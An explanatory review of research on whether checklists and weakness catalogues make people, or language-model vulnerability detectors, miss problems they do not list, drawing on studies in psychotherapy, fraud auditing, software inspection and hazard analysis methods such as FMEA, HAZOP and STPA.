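In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, Cwik, Papen and colleagues (2016) found a different way for a checklist to hide a real problem. They sent psychotherapists in Germany three written cases of patients with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder and borderline personality disorder. All 475 therapists who completed the study chose from the same 12 disorders or answered that no disorder was present. For 245 of them, clicking on a disorder opened a checklist of its symptoms. These therapists marked each symptom as present or absent, decided whether the patient met the criteria, and could then switch to another disorder.

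The checklists prevented many mistakes. Depending on the case, therapists without them had 2.6 to 5.3 times the odds of adding a disorder the patient didn't have. For the patients with anxiety and borderline personality disorder, they also had about five times the odds of choosing the wrong disorder. All of these odds compare the mistake with a correct diagnosis.

With the depressed patient, however, the odds that a therapist would find no disorder, rather than make the correct diagnosis, were about 20 times as high with the checklist as without it. The interval is wide, from about 5 to 100, but even the lower end is a large effect. The written case included enough symptoms to diagnose severe depression, though suicidal behaviour was not among them. Cwik and colleagues suggest that therapists became more cautious because they doubted individual symptoms and couldn't question the patient.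 There was no comparable increase in the other two cases, and therapists with checklists were more confident in all three.

These therapists missed depression even though it was one of the listed options. Many of them probably considered it and rejected it because the patient didn't seem to match the description. A software reviewer could likewise dismiss a password stored in an unusual place because it doesn't look like the sample code in a catalogue of weaknesses. The more exactly a list defines a failure, the easier it is to decide that a slightly different version doesn't qualify.

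The size of the effect is less certain than the interval suggests, because 357 of the 834 therapists who responded dropped out before finishing. Those who finished with checklists differed in age and experience from those who finished without them. Cwik and colleagues corrected for the differences they measured, but therapists who finished with a checklist may also have differed from the others in ways the study did not record.

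### Red flags for fraud

Auditors examine a company's accounts, give an opinion on whether they are fair, and assess the risk that someone has falsified them. Audit firms give their staff lists of warning signs, known as red flags, such as a board controlled by one family or pay that depends on aggressive sales targets. In most experiments on these lists, auditors read about a company and rate the risk of fraud, so the experiments measure how risky auditors think the company is rather than how many problems they find.

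Wood, in *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, describes an early experiment by Pincus (1989) that gave red-flag lists a poor reputation. Some auditors completed a questionnaire about possible signs of fraud and others worked without one. The questionnaire made no significant difference to risk ratings for a company with honest accounts, but auditors who used it gave lower ratings to a company that had committed fraud, so they were less able to tell the two companies apart.

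Pincus suggested two reasons. Auditors with the questionnaire may have considered fewer of the relevant facts, which would be close to displacement. Or they may have looked at a balanced set of good, neutral and bad signs, while the auditors without it concentrated on the bad ones. A fraudulent company can still look normal in most respects, so an auditor who ticks "no" beside most of the warning signs may feel reassured, even if the few that are present are serious.

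Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a real case in which the American financial regulator had taken action over a fraud. The auditors rated the risk and then planned the audit, some with a standard risk checklist and some without. Some also had a standard audit plan to work from, so there were only about 17 auditors for each combination. The auditors with the checklist again rated the risk lower, which was a worse rating because the company really was fraudulent. But a study of one fraudulent company can't show whether the checklist made auditors worse at recognising fraud or made them rate every company a little lower. Pincus's results for an honest company are some evidence against the second explanation.

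Wood's own experiment tested whether a list of red flags would increase dilution, the tendency to let irrelevant facts weaken a judgement. Wood gave 140 auditors from large firms a high-risk or low-risk version of a case about a publisher of college textbooks. About half of them filled in a list of 19 red flags. Some of the cases also contained irrelevant facts, such as the company cancelling one of its 11 holidays. These facts lowered the ratings of auditors with the list by 0.63 on a ten-point scale and raised the ratings of the other auditors by 0.15. The difference was only just significant, on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the two-sided version.

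The average ratings show no sign that the list made auditors worse at telling a risky client from a safer one, although Wood concludes that it impaired judgement. For the high-risk company, auditors with the list gave an average rating of about 6.7 and auditors without it about 6.3, which is the opposite of what Pincus found. For the low-risk company, the averages were about 5.2 and 5.5. The gap between the two versions of the company was therefore 1.5 points with the list and 0.8 without it, though groups of this size could produce that difference by chance. The experiment couldn't test what happens to signs that nobody has listed, because the signs that made the high-risk company risky, family control and pay tied to sales, closely matched entries on the list.

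Lists have helped with other audit tasks. Bierstaker and Thibodeau (2006), in *The effect of format and experience on internal control evaluation*, asked 73 auditors to look for design weaknesses in a company's internal controls. These are procedures that prevent errors and theft, such as a rule that one employee can't both approve a payment and make it. Auditors who filled out a questionnaire found more real weaknesses than auditors who described the controls in their own words. Finding weaknesses is closer to a reviewer's job than rating risk is, but the count doesn't separate weaknesses the questionnaire covered from those it didn't.

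### Software that decides what comes next

Seow (2011), in *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes*, looked separately at items that a list leaves out. The experiment concerned computerised decision aids, which prompt users to consider particular problems. A more restrictive aid has built-in rules that make users adapt their way of working to it. People who used the more restrictive version identified fewer of the problems that the aid hadn't prompted them to consider.

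Both groups had an aid, so the comparison can't establish that either version kept people from making findings they would have made without one. The restrictive version probably did, because it left them less room to pursue their own ideas. The result does show that the number of unlisted findings on the same task can depend on how tightly the tool restricts the user. People who design review software can change how restrictive it is without changing the list.

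### Complete disclosures and doubtful accounts

A checklist can also affect a judgement it doesn't cover. Accounting standards require companies to disclose certain facts, and audit firms use checklists to confirm that each one is disclosed. A company can make every required disclosure and still use a misleading method to calculate its profit.

van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker (2013), in *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, gave 55 auditors at a large Dutch firm two such cases. In one, a company wrote down the value of a patent in a way that held back profit for later years. In the other, it recorded profit from a construction contract early. Both methods were aggressive, but neither explicitly broke the rules. About half of the auditors first completed checklists of 14 and 11 disclosures, which they could answer without learning anything about whether the methods were appropriate.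 Everyone then rated how acceptable the methods were on an 11-point scale.

| Average acceptability | With the checklist | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | 6.22 | 4.21 |
| Construction contract | 5.78 | 4.21 |

These differences are large for lists that contained no relevant information. They were larger when the auditors' client was the company's management, which had proposed the accounting methods, than when it was an independent audit committee. The client's identity made no overall difference by itself. Van Rinsum and colleagues think a completed checklist gives auditors a justification for an answer that suits the client.

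The published version, *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2017), attributes the effect to "a less critical state of mind". The earlier paper contains some support for this explanation. The number of disclosures that an auditor marked as absent had no correlation with the ratings, which makes it more likely that the effect came from working through the list rather than from reassurance at finding more disclosures present. The auditors don't seem to have noticed any change. On average, all of the groups agreed afterwards that they had looked critically at the accounts.

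The more lenient auditors weren't necessarily wrong. The researchers made the cases ambiguous on purpose and told the auditors that there was no single correct answer. Some auditors may also have taken full disclosure as a sign of honest management, which isn't unreasonable. But the experiment does show that a routine check can change auditors' answers to a question it provides no evidence about. In a safety review, confirming that a developer has supplied every required document might similarly make a reviewer more willing to accept the argument in those documents.

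### Whether better checklists would solve the problem

Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, object to the conclusion that checklists make auditors worse at judging fraud. They say some of the criticism applies only when an individual auditor uses a generic list and combines the answers by intuition. They recommend lists tailored to the client and the task, and formal models to combine the answers into an overall assessment.

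This is a largely fair description of the fraud experiments. Asare and Wright used a standard checklist, and Wood took the red flags from a professional standard and included some that didn't apply to the client. The auditors made their own overall judgements. A poor result under those conditions doesn't show that every checklist would do as badly.

It is less clear that tailoring a list would remove the harm. The Dutch disclosure checklists contained items chosen for the accounting question in each case, but auditors still became more lenient after using them. The Berlin list was specific to shortness of breath, but students did no better, and perhaps worse, when the list left out the correct disease. Tailoring can increase the share of problems a list covers, but it doesn't obviously help with the problems it leaves out.

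The proposal to combine answers formally has some direct support. In an experiment by Eining and colleagues (1997), described by van Rinsum and colleagues, auditors with a checklist were no better at assessing fraud risk than auditors without one. Auditors with an expert system, a program that guides the user with built-in expertise, were better at distinguishing companies with fraud from those without it. This is roughly what Boritz and Timoshenko would predict. Wood similarly suggests that software could calculate an initial risk score from the auditor's answers.

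Simply dividing the judgement into parts seems less dependable. Favere-Marchesi (2013) found that audit managers who assessed the components of fraud risk separately saw more need to revise the audit plan than managers who only sorted the warning signs into categories. Simon, Smith and Zimbelman (2018) found that judging the likelihood and size of a risk separately made people less concerned about high-risk frauds than giving one overall judgement did.

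The experiments described here had people work alone with their lists, so the effect of checklists on teams remains mostly untested. Carpenter (2007) studied teams of auditors who discussed how fraud might occur. The teams produced fewer ideas in total than their members had produced separately, but more good ones, including some that nobody had thought of beforehand. They also rated the risk of fraud higher afterwards, especially when fraud was present. These results are encouraging for team reviews, but the study didn't test checklists. A team with a list might use the discussion to go beyond it or spend the meeting going through it line by line.

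A formal model can give proper weight to a serious red flag that an auditor would have averaged away, which answers one of Pincus's explanations, but only if somebody has put that sign into the model. This limitation matters more here than in the debate about fraud ratings. If an auditor notices something odd that the model doesn't cover, the score won't change, and a precise-looking number may be harder to dispute than a colleague's impression. Seow's results suggest that this is a real risk when the software also controls how the auditor works. A firm that adopts such a model would at least need to let auditors record what they notice outside it and change the assessment accordingly.

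## Experiments with checklists and weakness lists in software review

Researchers can plant flaws in a program, or agree on those already there, and count how many each software reviewer reports. This comes closer to measuring displacement than asking auditors to rate the risk of fraud. In most of the experiments, researchers reported only the total, but in one they also compared how well reviewers found the faults they were told to look for with how well they found the rest.

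### From a catalogue entry to a flaw

When something goes wrong, a program usually writes an error message to a log file so that engineers can find the cause later. *CWE-209* covers error messages that contain sensitive information their readers shouldn't see.

To use the entry, a reviewer finds each place where the program handles an error, works out what goes into the message, and asks who could read it. Here is a shortened piece of Java that saves a new user's account:

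```java
try {
    query.setString(1, email);
    query.setString(2, md5(password + salt));
    query.setString(3, salt);
    query.executeUpdate();
} catch (SQLException error) {
    log.write("Could not save account: " + query);
}
```

If the database rejects the new account, the program jumps to the last part and writes the whole query to the log. The query contains the user's email address, a hash of the password (a scrambled version that is hard to reverse) and the salt (a random string that the program mixes in before scrambling). Anyone who can read the log can try likely passwords until one gives the same hash.

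The code has a second flaw, CWE-327, the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm. MD5 is so fast to compute that an attacker can try many passwords quickly. A reviewer can easily see the name `md5` but must already know that it is unsafe. Finding the first flaw takes less background knowledge but more tracing, because the reviewer has to work out what `query` contains. Neither entry gives the reviewer a reason to check whether a stranger could register with somebody else's email address.

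### A security instruction, with and without a checklist

The example is a simplified version of code from an online experiment by Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*. They asked 150 people, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review 160 lines of Java containing both flaws. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups:

- The control group got no special instructions.
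- The second group was told to look for security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability.
- The third got the same instruction and a checklist of 22 items, cut down from a list of 78 by OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance.
- The fourth got the instruction and a tailored checklist of seven items, all relevant to this code.

Both checklists included an item for each flaw. Developers had to answer each item "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", and the software warned them about any they had skipped.

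| | Control | Instruction only | 22-item checklist | 7-item checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 33 | 41 | 35 | 41 |
| Found the error message flaw | 3% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Found the MD5 flaw | 21% | 61% | 57% | 68% |

(Braz and colleagues print 61% for the last figure, but they count 28 developers out of 41, which is 68%.)

The paper describes developers given a security instruction as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Across both flaws, the control group made 12% of the possible detections and the other three groups made 54%, so the probability of detection was about four and a half times as high.

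Neither checklist added a significant further gain. If we combine the two checklist groups and compare them with the group that had only the instruction, the difference is about zero for the error message and 2 percentage points for MD5, with a 95% interval of roughly 19 points either way. The experiment is good evidence against a gain as large as the 26 points that medical students got when their list included the right disease, but it could easily have missed a gain of 10 points.

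Developers' comments help explain why the checklists did so little. Of the 76 developers who had a checklist, 32 found it helpful, often because it prompted them to reread code. But six who missed the MD5 flaw said they lacked the knowledge to recognise it, and one of them had considered MD5 and thought it was a good choice. Asking whether the program uses a strong algorithm can't help a developer who wrongly believes that it does. A few developers read the checklist only after their review, or ignored it.

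The success of the plain instruction seems to conflict with the medical trials, where general advice to consider alternatives had no clear effect. One difference is that the doctors and students in those trials already knew they were looking for a disease. Many developers in the control group weren't looking for security problems, and one said they had concentrated on the structure and readability of the code. The instruction changed what the developers who received it were trying to find. It named a broad kind of problem rather than a specific flaw, so it is closer to a HAZOP guide word than to an entry on a failure list.

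This experiment couldn't detect displacement. Both flaws were on both checklists, and Braz and colleagues had removed other problems from the code, so there were no known unlisted flaws to score. For the same reason, we can't tell whether developers who were thinking about security overlooked ordinary bugs. The results also exclude 357 of the 522 people who opened the experiment, because they left before finishing, and a 22-item checklist might have driven away people who dislike checklists.

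### Reviewers who look for one class of fault

In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested whether people who concentrate on one class of fault become worse at finding others. Working in teams of three, 48 computer science graduate students reviewed requirements specifications, which state what a program must do before the program is written.

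One document described a system for monitoring the water level in a steam generator and had 42 known faults. The other described a car's cruise control and had 26. All of these faults were either in the original documents or introduced by accident when the researchers adapted the documents. Each student searched alone for up to two hours, and then the team met to agree on a list.

All the students had a list of eight categories of fault, such as missing functionality and inconsistent information. Those using the "ad hoc" method got no further help. Those using the checklist method also got detailed questions taken from industrial checklists. In the scenario method, each member of a team followed a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

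Students with a scenario were better than the others at finding the faults it was designed to uncover, and no worse at finding other faults. The experiment therefore found no displacement in reviewers. It comes unusually close to a direct test, because faults outside a student's scenario were in effect unlisted, and the ad hoc students served as a comparison group with no such focus.

The team scores are consistent with this. The scenarios covered fewer than half of all the faults, yet one student team that used them found 74% of the faults in the water-level document. If the scenarios' coverage was similar for that document, the team found at least a quarter of its faults without a scenario that covered them.

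This result has limitations. The groups were small, so a modest loss could easily have gone undetected. The ad hoc students had some help from the classification, which also reminded the students with a scenario that other kinds of fault existed. A reviewer who has only a failure list gets no such reminder. The faults outside the scenarios were also ordinary specification mistakes, and finding one may be much easier than imagining a failure that nobody has seen before.

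In a follow-up, *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone equipment. The table gives the average share of known faults that a team found.

| | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
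| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenario teams did best in every row, and checklist teams did worst. Among students, the difference between checklist and ad hoc teams was not statistically significant. Among professionals, ad hoc teams found about 26% of the faults and checklist teams about 16%, which was a significant difference. This is the most worrying result for checklists in these experiments, but each average comes from only four inspections by three teams, so one weak team could have changed it a lot.

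Porter and Votta could have investigated the shortfall further, because their answer key recorded which faults the checklist covered, which was most of them. If the professionals' shortfall was mainly on the faults the checklist left out, that would suggest displacement. If it was just as large on the faults the checklist covered, the checklist was probably just a poor use of two hours. The published rates combine all the faults, so we can't tell.

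The team meetings didn't help either. Professionals found about 5% of the faults for the first time in a meeting, but they also left off the final list about 7% that a member had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have talked these members out of their findings. Similarly, the medical students with an unhelpful list often wrote down the right disease and then chose another. Reviewers may be especially easy to talk out of an unlisted failure, because they can't point to an entry that supports it.

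Other experiments have mostly found little difference between checklists and unguided reading. Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading*, found no significant difference in students' defect detection, effort or false alarms. They cite a similar result by Lanubile and Visaggio for requirements documents. By contrast, Braz and colleagues cite an experiment by Oladele and Adedayo in which undergraduates with a checklist found more defects and raised half as many false alarms. Similar defect totals with and without a checklist could mean that the checklist had no effect, or that gains on listed defects cancelled out losses on unlisted ones.

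The evidence for scenarios is mixed too. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) describes two student experiments that didn't confirm the advantage of scenarios. In a meta-analysis of five experiments, scenarios did better overall, but the results varied widely. In an experiment by Cheng and Jeffery, ad hoc readers found more defects than readers using a different type of scenario, possibly because the ad hoc readers had more experience.

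### Two perspectives on the same code

Laitenberger and colleagues also worry that checklists drawn from past defects may make inspectors miss whole classes of new defects. Their experiment tested an alternative, perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer reads as someone with a particular job would.

They ran it with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, using six modules of the company's C code, each 375 to 915 lines long. For each module, the original programmer or another experienced developer planted defects of the kind the company usually found in testing. When a participant reported a genuine defect that nobody had planted, the researchers added it to the answer key. Each module ended up with 8 to 16 known defects.

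The checklist had 27 questions on one page, such as whether the code declares every variable before using it. In the other method, one reviewer acted as a code analyst, who drew a diagram of which functions call which, wrote down what each function did, and compared this with the specification. The second acted as a tester, who wrote test cases and worked through the code by hand to see what it would produce. All the developers used both methods, on different modules. The researchers then counted the distinct defects each pair found.

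Pairs found between 58% and 78% of the defects on average, depending on the run and the method. Those using perspective-based reading found more than those using the checklist in all three runs, by roughly 13, 9 and 15 percentage points, and spent less time per defect. In the first two runs, developers took longer to review a module with a perspective than with the checklist. In the third, they were quicker with a perspective, averaging 151 minutes against 168, and its advantage in defects found was at least as large as in the earlier runs, so extra time can't fully explain the advantage.

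The advantage may have come from dividing the work or from engaging more actively with the code. An analyst who has to write down what a function does can't skim it. A fairer test of dividing the work would give both members of a pair the same active task and compare them with pairs whose tasks differed.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the checklist blinded anyone, either. There was no unaided control group, because the company had paid for training and didn't want 60 engineers to spend more time on their usual informal checks. The researchers also gave each pair one score for all defects, rather than scoring those on the checklist separately. Many of the planted defects were probably of kinds the checklist covered, since it was a list of common mistakes in C.

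### Following the user, and following scattered code

In usage-based reading, reviewers follow use cases, which describe what users will do with the system, through the document one at a time. Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin compared this method with a checklist in an experiment with 23 master's students. The students who followed use cases were faster and more effective at finding the faults that would matter most to a user. Thelin, Andersson and colleagues confirmed the result in *A replicated experiment of usage-based and checklist-based reading* (2004).

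This matters for the weight *w* in the formula for when a list helps overall, because two methods can find the same number of faults but prevent different amounts of harm. A checklist that gives each question equal space doesn't direct reviewers' time to the most important questions unless its writer put those first.

Usage-based reading may be better than checklists only for some kinds of document. *Experimentation with usage-based reading* (Thelin, Erlansson and colleagues, 2003) found that the method was no better than a checklist for requirements inspections.

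In object-oriented languages such as Java, the code for one feature is often scattered across many parts of the program, so reviewers can't judge a line without looking elsewhere. In *Practical Code Inspection for Object-Oriented Systems*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood designed three review methods to deal with this and tested them with third-year computer science students, who read Java at about 100 lines an hour. One method used a specially adapted checklist, another had reviewers write a summary of what each piece of code should do, and the third had them follow a use case through the program. The checklist was the most effective, but the other two had noticeable strengths, and the researchers recommended combining the methods.

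A good checklist can therefore outperform the kinds of method that outperformed checklists in other experiments. The Bosch list contained questions about common mistakes in C, while this one directed students to a difficulty that the researchers had already identified. Its success suggests that a list's contents can matter as much as whether reviewers use one. But none of these comparisons included a control group that reviewed without any aid, so they can't show whether a checklist makes reviewers miss problems that aren't on it.

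### When different focuses cover more than one list

One reply to the worry about displacement is that members of a team can each concentrate on something different and cover what the others neglect. Laitenberger and colleagues worked out when this is true for two reviewers.

Suppose that a reviewer with a shared checklist has a probability *p* of finding any given defect. A reviewer with a special focus has a higher probability, *h*, of finding a defect inside that focus and a lower one, *q*, of finding a defect inside the other reviewer's focus. If the two search independently, a pair with the shared checklist misses a defect with probability (1 − *p*)², and a pair with different focuses misses it with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*). Different focuses are better when

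(1 − *h*)(1 − *q*) < (1 − *p*)²

When *p* is 0.5, the pair with the shared checklist finds 75% of all defects, and 25% of all defects are found by both members. Laitenberger and colleagues simulated inspections with three combinations of *h* and *q*. The table gives the expected results for a pair with different focuses.

| *h* | *q* | Found by at least one reviewer | Found by both | Found if outside both focuses |
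|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 89% | 37% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 82% | 10% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 64% | 6% | 19% |

In the third row, the pair does worse than with a shared checklist because each reviewer gains less inside their own focus than they lose outside it. The pair in the first row finds the most defects, even though it also has the highest count in the "found by both" column. This contradicts a common argument for dividing the work, that it stops reviewers from finding the same things twice. Little overlap between two reports therefore doesn't show a manager that the reviewers reviewed the software thoroughly.

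The last column extends the original model, which assumes that every defect lies within one of the two focuses. An unlisted failure lies in neither, so each reviewer has only the lower probability *q* of finding it, and the pair finds it with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)². In the second row, dividing the work raises detection of expected defects from 75% to 82%, while detection of unexpected ones is 23%. How bad that is depends on the alternative. Two unaided readers who each had an even chance of finding the unexpected defect would catch it 75% of the time, but two readers with a shared checklist might do much worse if the checklist also drew their attention away from unlisted defects.

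The case for different focuses therefore depends largely on how far *q* falls below *p*. In the experiment by Porter and colleagues, it apparently didn't fall at all. Students with a scenario were as good as the others at finding faults outside it, and in that situation dividing the work can only help. But 66% of the radiologists who searched for lung nodules missed a large breast mass, which suggests that *q* can be very low. Only 3% missed it in a second group, who searched for a broader range of abnormalities that included it. The students could find many of the other faults on the pages their scenario sent them to, whereas some radiologists may hardly have looked where the mass was. If that explains the difference, focuses that send every reviewer through the whole system should be safer than focuses that give each reviewer a separate part.

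The model also explains why perspective-based reading can look no better than a checklist when researchers test people one at a time. A reader who focuses on one area finds more defects there but fewer elsewhere, so the benefit appears only when somebody combines several readers' reports. Akinola and Osofisan cite an experiment on design diagrams in which checklist readers found 70% of the defects and perspective readers found 69%.

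Real pairs will usually do worse than the figures in the table because reviewers aren't independent. Two engineers with the same training tend to miss the same things, and giving them different instructions doesn't change what they know. A third reviewer with no assigned focus could help find the unexpected defects. If that person had a 50% chance of finding any given defect, the 23% in the second row would rise to 61%.

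### Language models with a catalogue of weaknesses

Researchers also use CWE to guide language models that look for vulnerabilities. Some of these systems limit what the model can report, which is a different problem from limiting what it detects.

*MulVul* (2026) describes a system of several language-model agents that sorts weaknesses into broad categories, such as injection, and specific types within each category. The system labels each piece of code with one or more of these types, or as not vulnerable. The set of types is fixed and has no catch-all category, so if the code has a flaw of another type, the system can only mislabel the flaw or pass the code as safe. A person reading the output couldn't tell whether the model had failed to detect the flaw or had detected it but had no way to report it.

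*VulnLLM-R* (2025) presents a model specialised for vulnerability detection, and its detection prompt has a different restriction. The model must decide whether a function is vulnerable and, if so, name exactly one CWE type, the most probable. It can choose from the whole catalogue, but if a function has two flaws, the format would make it leave one out, however well it had read the code.

The datasets used to test reviewing tools also have gaps. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) found 555 CWE types that reviewers may assign to real vulnerabilities but that have no vulnerable example in any dataset it analysed. Tools trained and tested on these datasets may therefore do worse on rare flaws than their scores suggest. This omission in the test data would also hide displacement, because researchers can't count a missed flaw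 that the dataset doesn't contain.

The wording of a request can also affect models more for some flaws than for others. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) measured, for nine CWE types, how susceptible models are to cognitive heuristics, such as the way a request frames the code. In one set of results, the average effect was nearly five times as large for division by zero as for double free, in which a program releases the same memory twice. An experiment that gave models a list and scored only one or two types of flaw could therefore be misleading about the rest.

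None of these results compares how many unlisted flaws a model finds with and without a list, so they don't show whether a weakness list makes a model miss flaws it would otherwise find. A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers could plant flaws of many types, put half of the types on a list, and have the same model review the code with and without the list, then swap the halves in a second round. The model would need to be free to report anything it found, in its own words.

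Such an experiment would have one advantage over all the human ones, because a model can review the same code again in a new session with no memory of the first, as many times as the budget allows. People remember the flaws in a program they have already reviewed, so Laitenberger and colleagues had to give their developers a different module for each method. The control would still not be completely unaided, because a model that learned from public text has probably read much of CWE.

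## Comparisons of HAZOP, FMEA and other hazard analysis methods

A software reviewer can usually read the finished code, but engineers who analyse a planned chemical plant have only drawings and must imagine what could go wrong. FMEA and HAZOP give them an order in which to do this. Several researchers have compared the hazards that different people found in the same system, whether those people used the same method or different ones. The hazards they found agree much less than one might expect from methods reputed to be systematic.

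### One pump, three methods

In a hypothetical cooling system, a pump draws coolant from a tank and sends it through a jacket around a reactor. A controller reads the reactor's temperature and speeds up the pump when the reactor gets hot. A separate switch stops the pump if its inlet pressure falls too low, because running short of liquid would damage the pump.

The design has a flaw that appears even when the controller, pump and switch all work as intended. When the reactor overheats, the controller speeds up the pump, which lowers the inlet pressure. If the tank is near the bottom of its normal range, the switch then stops the pump, and the overheating reactor loses its coolant.

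In an FMEA, the analysts write down what each component is for before they list its possible failures, with their causes and effects. They then score each failure for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. Finally, they recommend changes, starting with the highest numbers. Part of the table for the pump might look like this:

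| Component | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | Stops | Reactor gets no coolant | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 |
| Temperature sensor | Reads too low | Controller runs the pump too slowly | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 |
| Pressure switch | Doesn't stop the pump | Pump damages itself | 5 | 2 | 7 | 70 |

Multiplying the scores is questionable because, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, the scores only put failures in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. A minor fault that happens often could also score 192 (3 × 8 × 8), the same as the sensor. If the team raises the severity of both by one point, the minor fault goes up to 256 and the sensor only to 216. A team that acted on everything above 250 would then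 fix the minor fault but not the sensor.

ICI, a British chemical company, developed HAZOP in the early 1960s. According to ASEMS Online's *HAZOP*, a guide from the British Ministry of Defence, ICI had concluded that the quality of its existing reviews depended too heavily on who was on the team. In a HAZOP, the team takes one section of the plant at a time, states what should happen there, and applies each guide word to properties such as flow, temperature and pressure. Feltoe (2013) describes this as a line-by-line search for every deviation from the design intent that could have undesirable effects. For the coolant line, the team might record:

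| Guide word | Deviation | A cause the team might think of |
|---|---|---|
| No (flow) | No coolant reaches the reactor | Somebody left a valve shut after maintenance |
| More (temperature) | The coolant arrives too warm | The cooling tower can't cope on a hot day |
| Less (pressure) | Inlet pressure falls | The tank is low and the pump is running fast |
| Reverse (flow) | Coolant runs back towards the tank | The pump stops and a one-way valve sticks open |
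| Other than | The pipe carries something that isn't coolant | A contractor fills the tank with cleaning fluid |

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is newer and grew out of the engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains, Leveson's central idea was that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken part. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* sets out four steps. The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. They then ask how each command could be unsafe, and look for reasons why that might happen. For the pump, they might write:

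- The switch doesn't stop the pump when the inlet runs dry.
- The switch stops the pump while the reactor is hot.
- The controller speeds up the pump too late.
- The controller speeds up the pump but slows it again before the reactor has cooled.

The second line is the design flaw. When the analysts ask why the switch would do this, they can see from the diagram that it receives the inlet pressure but no information about the reactor's temperature.

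The next table compares how directly each procedure leads to four failures of this system.

| Failure | FMEA | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump's bearing seizes | Directly, under "pump" | Under "no flow" | As a reason why a command has no effect |
| The switch stops the pump while the reactor is hot | Easy to miss, because nothing has failed | If the team follows "less pressure" far enough | Directly |
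| The tank contains cleaning fluid | Easy to miss, because nothing has failed | Under "other than" | If the diagram includes the people who fill the tank |
| A power cut stops the pump and silences the alarm | Easy to miss, because the pump and the alarm have separate rows | Easy to miss if the pump and the alarm are in different sections | If the diagram includes the power supply |

Primatech, a consultancy that trains HAZOP leaders, suggests dealing with the last problem by adding "global" sections that cover the whole plant. The table covers only the procedures. A good engineer could find all four failures with any of these methods, or without using one, so we need experiments to tell how much the choice of method matters.

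### Two analysts and one braking system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a system that warns a driver of an obstacle and brakes automatically if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second carried out an FMEA from the same description without looking at the STPA results. Each researcher took as long as they needed, and the two analyses took about the same time.

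The STPA analyst found 22 hazards and the FMEA analyst found 21. Sulaman and colleagues count 13 as shared, which leaves 30 distinct hazards. The 13 shared hazards are from the FMEA list and match only 11 on the STPA list, because two STPA hazards each covered two FMEA hazards. The FMEA analyst therefore missed half of the STPA analyst's hazards, and the STPA analyst missed 8 of the FMEA analyst's 21.

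STPA had a small advantage in finding hazards caused by interactions between components, as its developers would predict. Judging by the published percentages, there were five such hazards, of which the STPA analyst found all five and the FMEA analyst found three. But the STPA analyst missed the possibility of an attacker impersonating one of the car's sensors, as well as a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which had one of the highest risk scores in the FMEA. Neither analyst found any hazard that Sulaman and colleagues classed as human error, possibly because the system needs little human input.

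The comparison had one person per method, so we can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person. It is still a useful check on a literature that mostly favours STPA, because many of the earlier comparisons, as Sulaman and colleagues note, came from people who had helped to develop STPA. In one of them, Ishimatsu and colleagues (2014) reported that an STPA of an unmanned cargo spacecraft identified every cause in the official fault tree analysis, plus others. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA, over functional hazard analysis.

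Raw counts can mislead when the methods count different things. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, list a 2016 study by Pawlicki and colleagues that applied FMEA and STPA to a form of high-precision radiotherapy. The FMEA produced 132 failure modes, while the STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them. FMEA looks more thorough if we compare its failure modes with the unsafe control actions, but much less thorough if we compare them with the scenarios.

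### Separate teams in the same hospital service

Two teams can also get different results with the same method, which is a problem for FMEA as well as HAZOP. In a 2009 study by Shebl and colleagues, two groups of hospital staff each carried out an FMEA of the same process. They mapped the process similarly, but only a small number of risks appeared in both analyses, and the groups disagreed about how severe those were.

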